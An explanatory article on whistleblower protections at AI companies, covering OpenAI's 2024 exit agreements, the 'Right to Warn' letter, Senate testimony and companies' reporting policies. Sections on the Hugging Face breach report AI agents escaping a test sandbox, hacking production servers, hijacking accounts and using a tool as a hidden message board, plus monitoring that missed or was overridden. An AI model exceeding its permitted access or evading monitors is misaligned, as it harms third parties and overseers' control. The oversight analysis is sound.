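# Whistleblower protections at AI companies: anonymous reporting, non-retaliation and public disclosure as a last resort

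## The OpenAI exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" proposal

A whistleblower is a person, usually an employee, who learns of wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation and reports it to a manager, a board of directors, a regulator or the press. Laws that protect whistleblowers mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, but staff at companies developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may come to believe that a system is dangerous even though nobody has broken a law. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, defines this kind of warning, a "risk-related concern", in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* as an argument that a system is causing harm now or could cause harm later.

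In May 2024, Vox revealed the terms that OpenAI set for departing staff who wanted to keep equity they had already earned. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to grant their staff a "right to warn".

### Employment terms that discourage warnings

Most employees in the United States work at will, meaning either side may end the job at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid. An employer can therefore dismiss someone for giving a warning, unless a law protects that warning. Contracts can also discourage employees from speaking out. A confidentiality agreement, also known as a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, forbids an employee to pass on non-public information, so a researcher who tells a journalist about an unpublished safety test breaches it. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the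 company, even if the criticism is true and reveals nothing secret, so a researcher may breach it just by calling the company's published safety report careless.

How much a confidentiality agreement covers depends on its definitions. Confidential information can mean any non-public information about a company, including internal discussions and safety results. Trade secrets are narrower, covering only information that is commercially valuable because it is secret. Saunders describes them as information about how a system works that another organisation could use to copy it. He gives the example of a company whose staff say openly in internal discussions that they do not care whether its AI makes fair decisions. A broad agreement would forbid an employee from repeating this outside the company, even though it would reveal nothing about the technology.

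AI companies give their staff much of their pay as equity, meaning shares or share-like units, which vests (becomes the employee's) over time on a schedule in their contracts. Employees who leave lose any equity that has not yet vested. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over safety, said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his equity would have vested. Some companies have shortened the wait. OpenAI cut it from the customary twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending the wait altogether, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025).

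Kelsey Piper, who reported on OpenAI's agreements for Vox, wrote that employees think of vested equity like salary they have already been paid, and don't expect a company to take it back. But shares in a private company don't trade on a stock market, so their holders must wait for an opportunity to sell. Large private companies hold tender offers from time to time, in which employees and former employees may sell their shares. A company that decides who may take part has leverage over former staff even if it never cancels their shares.

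### What departing staff had to sign

An employee who resigned from OpenAI in the spring of 2024 received a letter about their departure and a contract titled General Release. In the letter, OpenAI (2024) told holders of vested units that they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep the units. But the contract became void if the employee did not sign it within seven days.

All OpenAI offered employees in return for signing the General Release (the "consideration", in contract law) was that they would keep their vested units. The employee waived every claim against the company that could legally be waived, including claims over retaliation and whistleblowing, and agreed to settle disputes in private arbitration instead of court. The employee also promised, with no end date, not to make disparaging statements about OpenAI to any third party in a manner "reasonably calculated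 to harm OpenAI's reputation".

The confidentiality clause covered far more than trade secrets. Its examples included "policies, operational procedures, staffing, practices, contract provisions and philosophies", and employees needed written consent from OpenAI's chief operating officer to disclose any of it. They could share the agreement's terms only with a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and their immediate family. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could recover the equity and its legal costs.

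Under the contract, former employees could still file charges with state and federal agencies and give them information, though they waived any money they might receive as a result. (OpenAI's agreements became the subject of a 2024 complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets.) The right to contact agencies was of limited use to someone worried about a danger that no agency regulated. That person might want to consult an outside scientist or speak to a reporter, but the contract prohibited both if the conversation involved confidential information or damaging criticism.

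Secrecy about the agreement also misled outsiders, who could not tell whether former OpenAI staff rarely criticised the company because they were satisfied or because they had signed away the right to complain.

Vox obtained emails that show how OpenAI applied the deadlines. When one departing employee asked for another week to review the documents, a representative replied that the release had to be signed within seven days. When another asked for two more weeks, the company warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and said it was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Piper consulted, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

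Most of the former employees gave in and signed. One refused to sign the first version and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him different paperwork and dropped its threat to cancel his units, but told him that he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" unless he signed. He would have kept his equity with no practical way to sell it.

### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

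Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher forecasting AI progress. He resigned in April 2024, writing to his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He refused to sign the exit agreement. In a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he recalled that the paperwork and his exchanges with the company had made clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he did not sign. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more. He told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical, and the company accepted his decision.

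The units had no market price, and estimates of the sum at stake vary. Kokotajlo put it at roughly $1.7 million in a New York Times interview republished by the NZ Herald, while TIME gave approximately $2 million. In a forum thread where the user simeon_c asked whether donors might compensate him, Kokotajlo wrote that the equity was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. He confirmed that he meant 85 dollars of every 100 they would otherwise have had.

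For that price he kept little more than the right to criticise OpenAI. He pointed out in the same thread that he was "still under confidentiality obligations" from the agreement he signed when he joined. Refusing the exit contract only kept him from taking on new ones.

In Vox's first report, published on 17 May 2024, Piper described an agreement that barred former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised publicly. He wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said he had not known about it.

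Piper's second report, on 22 May, made that last statement harder to believe. Under the documents that created the holding company for OpenAI's equity, former employees would lose their vested units if they did not sign a release within 60 days. The company could also, at its own discretion, reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero and choose who could sell in a tender offer. Altman had signed these documents on 10 April 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a leaked message that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. Kwon himself had signed the letter with the 60-day condition. Gizmodo thought the papers suggested that Altman knew about the clauses. His signature does not prove that he read every clause, but OpenAI gave no direct answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the documents without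 his knowledge.

On 23 May the company backed down and wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. It told them it would not enforce their non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms, and it also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would release former employees from their existing obligations "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. That exception may be why Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported the release of "a majority" of past employees rather than all of them.

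OpenAI retreated less than 60 days after Kokotajlo resigned, so it never had to decide whether to carry out its threat against him. OpenAI says it never carried out the threat against anyone. The threat may still have worked, since most of those who left had signed and had kept quiet about signing.

OpenAI did not clearly promise to let its critics take part in tender offers. Its spokesperson told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", without saying whether their ability to sell could depend on what they said or signed. The company's concessions also covered criticism and equity but not confidentiality, so former employees who called OpenAI reckless still could not safely describe the internal evidence for that claim.

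### The letter of 4 June 2024

Kokotajlo helped to organise the open letter that followed twelve days later, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Seven of its thirteen signatories gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler were former OpenAI employees. Ramana Kumar had worked at Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda still worked at Google DeepMind and had previously worked at Anthropic. The six who signed anonymously were four current and two former OpenAI employees. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that the current employees feared retaliation. Retaliation here means any penalty for raising a concern, from dismissal to the loss of equity or references.

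The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Nanda wrote, in a post that Mowshowitz reproduced, that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employer and had signed partly to show that the demand was not just about OpenAI.

The signatories argued that employees are among the few people able to hold AI companies to account as long as governments do not oversee them effectively. They asked the companies to commit to four principles. These were not draft laws, and Saunders acknowledged that putting them into practice would require working out many details.

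The first principle responds directly to the OpenAI affair. A company would neither make nor enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risk-related concerns, and it would not punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". "Hindering" is broader than "cancelling" and seems to cover exclusion from a tender offer, which Saunders complained OpenAI had still not ruled out. He reads this principle as covering only public information and personal opinion, not company secrets.

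The second principle deals with confidential information. A company would provide a verifiably anonymous process for reporting concerns, meaning that reporters could check for themselves that the company has no way to learn who they are. Reports would go to the company's board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Saunders wants all of them to receive a report at the same time, so that someone without a conflict of interest can assess it. The independent organisation would have to keep the details confidential, but it should have enough standing to announce that it had received a number of concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly on some issue. His example of a bad process is a telephone line to a single board member who can recognise the caller and has reason to keep an embarrassing report quiet.

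Under the third principle, a company would support a culture of open criticism and allow current and former staff to raise risk-related concerns with the board, regulators, an independent organisation or the public, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property. Saunders interprets this as letting staff disclose the large body of confidential information that has no competitive value, such as the remarks about fair decisions in his earlier example. A company would violate the principle if it invited frank posts about its safety work and then quietly reprimanded employees who wrote negative ones. An employee would abuse the principle if she used such an invitation to complain about her manager.

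The NZ Herald article describes the letter as a call to end non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements. The letter itself is more modest. It accepts that companies may protect trade secrets, but opposes agreements broad enough to block any discussion of risk.

In the fourth principle, the signatories ask companies not to retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". As in the second principle, an adequate process is one that lets employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Where such a process exists, employees must use it first and may go to the public only if it fails. Until then, they remain free to go to the public from the start, though they should always avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. This gives companies a reason to build a good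 process, since they cannot expect concerns to stay private without one.

Saunders illustrates the sequence with an imaginary employee, Eve, whose company promises to answer anonymous reports within 30 days. Eve submits a concern, hears nothing for 30 days and then talks to a reporter, revealing as little confidential information as she can. She would be in the wrong if she ignored a working process and posted intellectual property on social media. The letter itself contains no deadline, and the signatories do not specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. It is also unclear how the third and fourth principles fit together. Read alone, the third seems to let an employee publish confidential information at any time, provided it is not a trade secret, whereas the fourth would have the employee raise the same concern through the process first.

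Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, objected publicly that the letter would in effect give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will". OpenAI's official reply was milder. It agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reported, pointed to its existing anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders. By the letter's standard, a hotline is adequate only if reports also reach regulators and an independent organisation. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found few specific allegations in the accompanying interviews and suggested that the signatories' agreements might still prevent them from saying more.

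The employees argue that people inside AI companies must be free to warn people outside them, because insiders know of risks that others cannot see and their employers have financial reasons to play those risks down. The companies argue that confidentiality protects valuable and sometimes dangerous information, and the trust that lets staff speak frankly, so concerns should normally go through internal channels such as hotlines and board committees. Advocates of legislation say that a company's promises do little to protect people it can dismiss at will, and that only the law can protect them.

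## The case for letting employees warn outsiders

The employees who signed the open letter argue that AI companies have to share little of what they know and that sharing more could hurt the companies. They also argue that an employee who may speak only to managers can't warn anyone except the people who may be causing the problem.

Some steps of this argument are weaker than they were in June 2024, and others have gained evidence.

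### What companies know and what they have to share

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says that companies hold non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how likely different harms are. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites an index that scored fourteen major developers on what they disclosed in 2024. The developers averaged 47% for disclosing risks, 31% for disclosing how they reduce those risks, and 15% for disclosing their models' effects once in use. Outsiders could therefore learn more about the risks a company recognised than about what it was doing to reduce them.

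The signatories complained that companies had "only weak obligations" to tell governments any of this, and none to tell civil society. That is less true now that California and the European Union require developers to report serious incidents. But a company files an incident report after something has gone wrong, and it writes the report itself. The rules may also not cover some systems. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, pointed out that European reporting rules may not apply to the model that carried out most of the attack, which OpenAI used only internally.

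Companies do sometimes disclose such things voluntarily. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had hacked real systems during testing. They may have found these cases only when OpenAI's trouble prompted them to look, but either way, the public heard about them only after another company's failure had become news. OpenAI also left a good deal out of its own disclosures. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained in September that the company had not said how often its models had reached the internet without permission, or whether it had told any government agency about the incident.

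The signatories say that companies cannot all be relied on to volunteer what they know because they have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", which special corporate governance arrangements do not remove. OpenAI's 2024 release of GPT-4o fits this description. According to the Sun Journal, testers squeezed the safety evaluations into a single week despite employees' complaints. By contrast, Sabin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was delaying its Astra model while it reconsidered its safety practices. But by then the breach was public and state attorneys general were asking questions, so the delay is little evidence of how OpenAI would treat a warning that only its own staff had heard.

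Federal oversight hasn't removed the need for employees to act as a check, either. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers speak out, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's treatment of its own staff showed why that policy was dangerous.

The signatories' point about legality has held up best. A company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may break no law, as Bommasani and colleagues note. *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), by the campaign group Demand Progress, cites a Reuters report in which Meta employees warned that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had rejected parental controls for the company's chatbots. An employee might think that choice harmful to children but be unable to name a law it broke. Some newer state laws protect a wider range of warnings, but most older ones protect only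 people who report a violation.

### Saunders before the Senate, and the California report

William Saunders made this argument to a US Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024. In his prepared statement, *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he said that OpenAI had, for long periods, had security flaws that would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

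Platformer had observed in June that the signatories made few specific allegations. Saunders's allegation was specific, and it fit their argument. Outsiders could not have discovered the flaws, OpenAI was publicly claiming to take security seriously, and a company does not necessarily break the law by leaving its models easy to steal. But Saunders did not say whether OpenAI had since fixed the flaws, so the senators could not tell how much danger remained.

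Saunders also said that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" in testing its models for dangerous capabilities. He thought this mattered more with each new system, since the latest one, o1, could already help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI had set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control systems that might manipulate their supervisors. He told the senators that the team no longer existed and that its leaders had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

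His forecast that a company could plausibly build artificial general intelligence (a system able to do most jobs that humans do) within three years was based partly on o1's results on problems from an international computer science competition. OpenAI had already announced those results, so outside experts could assess them about as well as he could. An insider deserves most deference on facts that only insiders can observe, such as the state of the access controls, and less on predictions.

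Saunders asked Congress to give insiders a clear point of contact and legal protection when they use it. He did not want the country to rely on whistleblowers alone. He also called for outside testing before and after a model's release, with the results shared, and for an independent oversight organisation.

Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the California report in the same month. Bommasani and colleagues published it in June 2025 and listed whistleblower protections among the key ways to make AI companies more transparent, alongside outside evaluations and public reporting. They call their approach "trust but verify", since developers understand their systems best but others must be able to check their claims. The report suggests that policymakers consider protecting warnings about more than lawbreaking, perhaps by covering "good faith" reports of risk, as some cybersecurity rules do.

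The report leaves open whether protection should extend to contractors. Covering them would make companies more accountable but would also require extra reporting channels. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Irregular, a contractor helping to run safety tests for Meta, had wrongly given a model access to the internet. Meta had told the model to hack a fictitious company, and it broke into a real one whose website used the same name. Anthropic traced three cases of its own to the same error by the same contractor. The first people able to notice such a mistake might be the contractor's employees rather than the AI company's.

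Bommasani and colleagues support the letter's account of the problem more than its proposed solution. Their examples of who might receive whistleblowers' reports are a company's board and a designated government body, not the press. They deliberately don't address how whistleblower protections would interact with confidentiality agreements, and they take no position on any particular bill.

### Who notices wrongdoing first

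Nobody has published comparable statistics for AI, so the best available numbers come from research on corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged fraud from 1996 to 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. For each case, they identified who first brought the fraud to light.

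Apart from the companies' own management, employees exposed the largest share of the frauds, though only 17%. The media and industry regulators each exposed 13%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. Employees therefore exposed more than any one group of professionals whose job is to catch fraud. Their share depended on what they stood to gain. In healthcare, where federal law pays people who expose fraud against government programmes, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Many employees in those other industries presumably knew something and kept quiet.

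The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members about the cases they investigate, most of which involve staff stealing from or cheating their own employer. Its 2024 *Report to the Nations* covers 1,921 cases. Tips uncovered 43% of them, and employees supplied 52% of the tips, so employees' tips exposed about 22% of the frauds, compared with 14% for internal audits. However, many of those tips went to a manager or a company hotline, so the figures are better evidence for listening to employees than for letting them warn outsiders.

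Fraud also differs from AI risk because at least one insider always knows about it, since somebody committed it and hid it. A dangerous ability in an AI model may be something that nobody has noticed yet. Bommasani and colleagues observe that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to identify harms from technology. But harms tend to appear once people are using a product, and before release hardly anyone outside the company can examine a model.

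In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who then wrote to its oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni claim that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". They had an obvious interest in saying so, but in the same sentence they add that they rely on outside experts to work out what to do about those risks. This second claim is more modest, and it is a better argument for letting safety staff and outside experts talk.

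### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit security flaws, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out, ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, according to Casar.

Months earlier, according to the New York Times, two OpenAI employees had told executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, and the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Twenty House Democrats led by Casar repeated this account in a letter to Sam Altman on 29 October, described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Their letter cites the newspaper, so it is not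 independent confirmation. The lawmakers also pointed out that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered Casar's earlier questions on 31 August.

OpenAI's disclosures since then make the complaint look well founded. Its agents first crossed the boundary to the internet on 26 May. Around that time, an internal team noticed agents online and saw one using a software tool as an improvised message board. That same month, agents hijacked user accounts on Hugging Face and probed the site for weaknesses, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to the message board but decided that the test did not need to stop. The company's security systems flagged suspicious activity again on 5 July, but testing continued. OpenAI later conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight",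 some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

There is also some evidence that better monitoring would have helped. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. A replay is an easier test than a live attack because the company already knew what kind of attack to look for. Even so, 30 hours is a long warning when much of the damage at Hugging Face took only 13 hours.

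Insiders did not see everything first in this case. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that OpenAI's staff did not realise the agents had broken out again until Hugging Face disclosed that unknown AI models had hacked it. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that employees were unaware for several days. The victim discovered the attack, but insiders had spotted some of the early signs and the weakness that let it go unnoticed. A warning needs to be about such signs and weaknesses if it is to arrive in time.

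We can only guess whether a warning to outsiders would have prevented the breach. A regulator or an independent organisation might have lacked the power to stop the tests, or might have agreed with the executives. But it would have had no product to ship, and it could have asked whether OpenAI had confirmed that its isolated test environment was in fact isolated. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) asked this in a letter from several states, but only after the damage was done. Outsiders also could not tell how far up the company the breaches had been reported. In September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) was still asking when OpenAI had told its Safety and Security Committee about them.

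Something similar had happened earlier at OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo criticising the company's cybersecurity and got no response, and a major security incident followed. People remember both warnings because something then went wrong, whereas warnings that come to nothing rarely make the news. The two cases therefore show that employees can be right, but not how often they are.

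### Partial views, false alarms and grievances

An engineer who worries about a flaw may not know that another team has fixed it, or that executives have already weighed the risk and accepted it. The Hugging Face breach shows how scattered knowledge can be inside a company. One team saw the agents' message board in May, and different signs reached the on-call staff in June. At first, OpenAI as a whole thought the breach was a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company only later concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies", meaning methods their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks.

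Outsiders can have a partial view too. Casar wrote that OpenAI gave outside investigators six days of supervised access and let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. If everyone sees only part of what happened, that is a reason to have somebody who can collect several reports and ask the company for its side. An expert body that receives reports from many employees is better placed to do this than a journalist with one source, provided that the company answers its questions.

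False alarms are a more serious worry, because they take up time and can damage a company that has done nothing wrong. The harm depends on who receives the report. Suppose that checking a report takes $20,000 worth of an expert's time and that catching a real danger early saves $10 million. Checking every report then pays for itself as long as more than one in 500 is right. Sending every report straight to a newspaper would be justified only if a much larger share were right, since a false story does its harm before anyone has checked it. Employees' inside knowledge is therefore a stronger argument for confidential reports to outside experts than for publication, and under the signatories' own principles, employees would use such a channel first where one exists.

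Warnings can also be wrongly counted as false alarms. The employees who objected to the rushed tests of GPT-4o expected the model to pass them. They were complaining that OpenAI had treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought, which could be true even if the model was safe. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy lead, made a related criticism of a company blog post in 2025, saying it seemed to set up a burden of proof under which "concerns are alarmist" unless staff have overwhelming evidence of imminent danger (Fortune, 2025). Employees will rarely have that much evidence before an accident, particularly if their concern is that nobody is collecting it.

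Some employees will speak up because they dislike a manager, lost an argument about strategy or want to hurt a former employer. Such motives are a good reason to check a report carefully, but they do not settle whether it is true. Whether the healthcare frauds in Dyck, Morse and Zingales's study were real did not depend on whether the person who exposed them wanted the reward. Saunders told the senators that he had resigned because he had lost faith in OpenAI's ability to make responsible decisions on its own, and a sceptical senator could have held that against him. But anyone whom OpenAI allowed to inspect its security records could have found out whether his claim about the access controls was true, whatever his motives.

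## The companies' case for confidentiality, and the policies they have adopted

Anyone who inspected OpenAI's security records to check Saunders's claim would also learn where the company was weak. AI companies argue that much of what their staff know could similarly help a thief, a competitor or a terrorist as well as a regulator trying to protect the public. The companies would rather hear concerns internally, and since 2024 two of them have published policies that tell staff how to raise them.

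### Why companies want to hear concerns first

A leak could help a competitor copy a model. xAI (2025), which makes the Grok models, says in its safety framework that it guards the records of its models' reasoning because other developers can use them to reproduce advanced abilities with far less computing power. A competitor would need these records in bulk, so a few excerpts in a newspaper wouldn't be enough. But some small leaks are dangerous too. If Saunders had published the technical details of OpenAI's security flaws before the company fixed them, he would have shown thieves how to steal GPT-4.

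Some safety findings carry the same danger. xAI filters out requests for help with particular steps in making a biological weapon, such as getting round controls on laboratory supplies. It will release a model only if the model answers fewer than one in twenty of the restricted questions in an internal test. An employee could safely argue in public that this limit is too lax, but to prove that the filters were failing, she might have to show which questions got through.

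xAI therefore reserves the right to redact what it publishes "to protect public safety, national security, and our intellectual property". But it also says it may give unredacted versions to government agencies and to outside testers it has vetted. If those people can handle dangerous findings from the company, they could presumably handle them from an employee. The danger is a good reason to choose outside recipients carefully, but not to do without them. And because xAI gives commercial and safety reasons in the same breath, readers can't tell which of them explains any particular redaction.

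The companies also worry about trust between colleagues. In its current whistleblowing policy, OpenAI (2026) promises to protect "robust and good faith internal discussion, disagreement, and debate". A researcher who expects a colleague to pass her messages to a reporter will write more cautiously or not write at all, and then her managers will miss her warning too. This argument is the companies' best reply to the open letter, whose signatories also want frank criticism inside companies.

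OpenAI adds that judging a safety concern can be "a high context endeavor", so colleagues who know how a test was run are better placed to do it. It asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether the people who made it meant well, reasoned soundly and debated it properly. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". No company could function if everyone who lost an argument filed a complaint. But well-meaning people can talk themselves into a dangerous decision, especially when they all face the same launch date. The colleagues with the most context are also often the ones who made the decision.

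Finally, insiders can act fastest. OpenAI says it wants internal reports so that it can "understand issues early", and nobody outside the company could have stopped its runaway test within the hour. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that campaigns for whistleblowers and supports people who work in AI, cites some of the best evidence for this argument in its open call, *AI Companies*. Researchers at George Washington University analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US firms in 2020, and found that firms with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. EQS, which sells whistleblowing software, surveyed more than 1,200 companies. Of those that had lost money to misconduct, a third had uncovered over 80% of the damage through their whistleblowing channels.

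Internal reporting is the fastest channel, but it is only useful if the people who receive the report are willing to act. Neither study shows that an internal report gets a problem fixed when fixing it would delay a product. OpenAI's on-call staff saw an alert and let the runaway test continue.

Internal reporting may also be the riskiest channel for the employee. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) involved people who had first reported internally. That share is high partly because most people start internally, including about 75% of those with successful SEC cases in 2021. If both figures described the same group, people who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not. The figures describe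 different groups, so the true ratio could be quite different, but it would be surprising if there were no difference, since a company can only punish an employee it knows has complained.

The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had also lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* recounts that Anthropic criticised the whistleblower provisions of a 2024 California bill before eventually backing the bill, then openly supported the law California passed in 2025. The article, by a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, says executives "rightly fear" that staff could release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing.

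### OpenAI's first policy and the campaign for publication

Reasons for keeping model designs secret do not apply to the rules for reporting a concern. OpenAI was the first major AI company to publish its rules, in October 2024, five months after Vox revealed OpenAI's exit agreements. In its three-page Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI (2024) told staff they had a responsibility to speak up about misconduct.

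*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) presents AIWI's review of OpenAI's policy, carried out with a group of lawyers and scholars. The reviewers liked that contractors could use the policy as well as employees, that it covered breaches of the staff handbook as well as the law, and that an anonymous hotline let investigators exchange messages with the person reporting. They also thought that seven problems would deter a well-informed employee from using it. Among these problems, OpenAI did not promise to tell people who report concerns what became of their reports, did not say who could learn their names, and left it unclear what would trigger an independent investigation. It was also unclear whether anyone could enforce the promise of no retaliation in court, since US technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss staff at will.

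AIWI's first objection was that OpenAI's legal team controlled the process. A company's lawyers have a duty to the company. If an employee tells them that executives ignored a safety problem, those lawyers may later have to defend the executives' decisions, perhaps against that employee. Transformer makes the same criticism. AIWI also quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, that company lawyers have no obligation to pass such complaints to the government. The center generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by lawyers.

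In July 2025 AIWI launched a campaign called "Publish Your Policies", which more than 35 signatories joined, including former AI company employees, legal experts and academics. It rated six companies on how much they disclosed:

- **Level 0:** the company says that it has a policy, or gives a contact address.
- **Level 1:** it publishes the policy, including who may report, who investigates, how long this takes and what protection reporters get.
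- **Level 2:** it also publishes evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and how many reporters later left the company.

All six companies reached Level 0, only OpenAI reached Level 1, and none reached Level 2. The ratings measure openness, not quality, so a company could publish a very poor policy and still reach Level 1. AIWI argues that publication would still let outsiders find the gaps and let job applicants compare employers, and that policies contain no trade secrets. Companies in other industries, such as the chip equipment maker ASML and the brewer Heineken, publish their whistleblowing policies. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

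AIWI had also interviewed current and former AI company staff and contractors, and says a large share did not know or understand their company's reporting system. Staff need to know how to raise concerns if a company wants to hear them first, but one respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said managers automatically found out when someone took training on how to report. AIWI gives no numbers, and people who answer a whistleblower group's questions are probably more worried than most.

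One company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Karl Koch, who leads AIWI with Maximilian Nebl, told Transformer that AIWI had offered to help the company both before and after the launch. The campaign had also approached the company's employees directly, which may be what upset it. Koch would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it privately, so others cannot ask for its side of the story.

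### Anthropic's policy on its own safety framework

Anthropic became the second company to publish its whistleblowing policy, in December 2025. Koch welcomed the fact that no regulator or scandal had forced it to. But the policy covers only concerns that Anthropic has failed to comply with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic has separate, unpublished policies for other misconduct and breaches of the law.

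According to AIWI, Anthropic wrote the policy for its employees and board members, though research partners and organisations that test its models also seem able to use it. They can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan when Anthropic published the policy, or to the company's president if they concern that officer. So the first person to judge whether Anthropic has broken its safety framework is a senior figure responsible for that framework, who will understand the report better than a lawyer would but may also have made the decision being reported.

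On its Transparency Hub, updated on 23 July 2026, Anthropic describes two other routes: an emergency system for potentially harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements. It still describes the anonymous channel as specifically for violations of its RSP commitments. An employee who believes that Anthropic is following the RSP but that the RSP is inadequate could use the forum, but Anthropic doesn't say that she could do so anonymously.

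This limit matters more when a company rewrites its framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. That same week, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported on a review for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. The reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. Once a company drops a commitment, employees can no longer report the company for breaking it, even if the danger hasn't changed.

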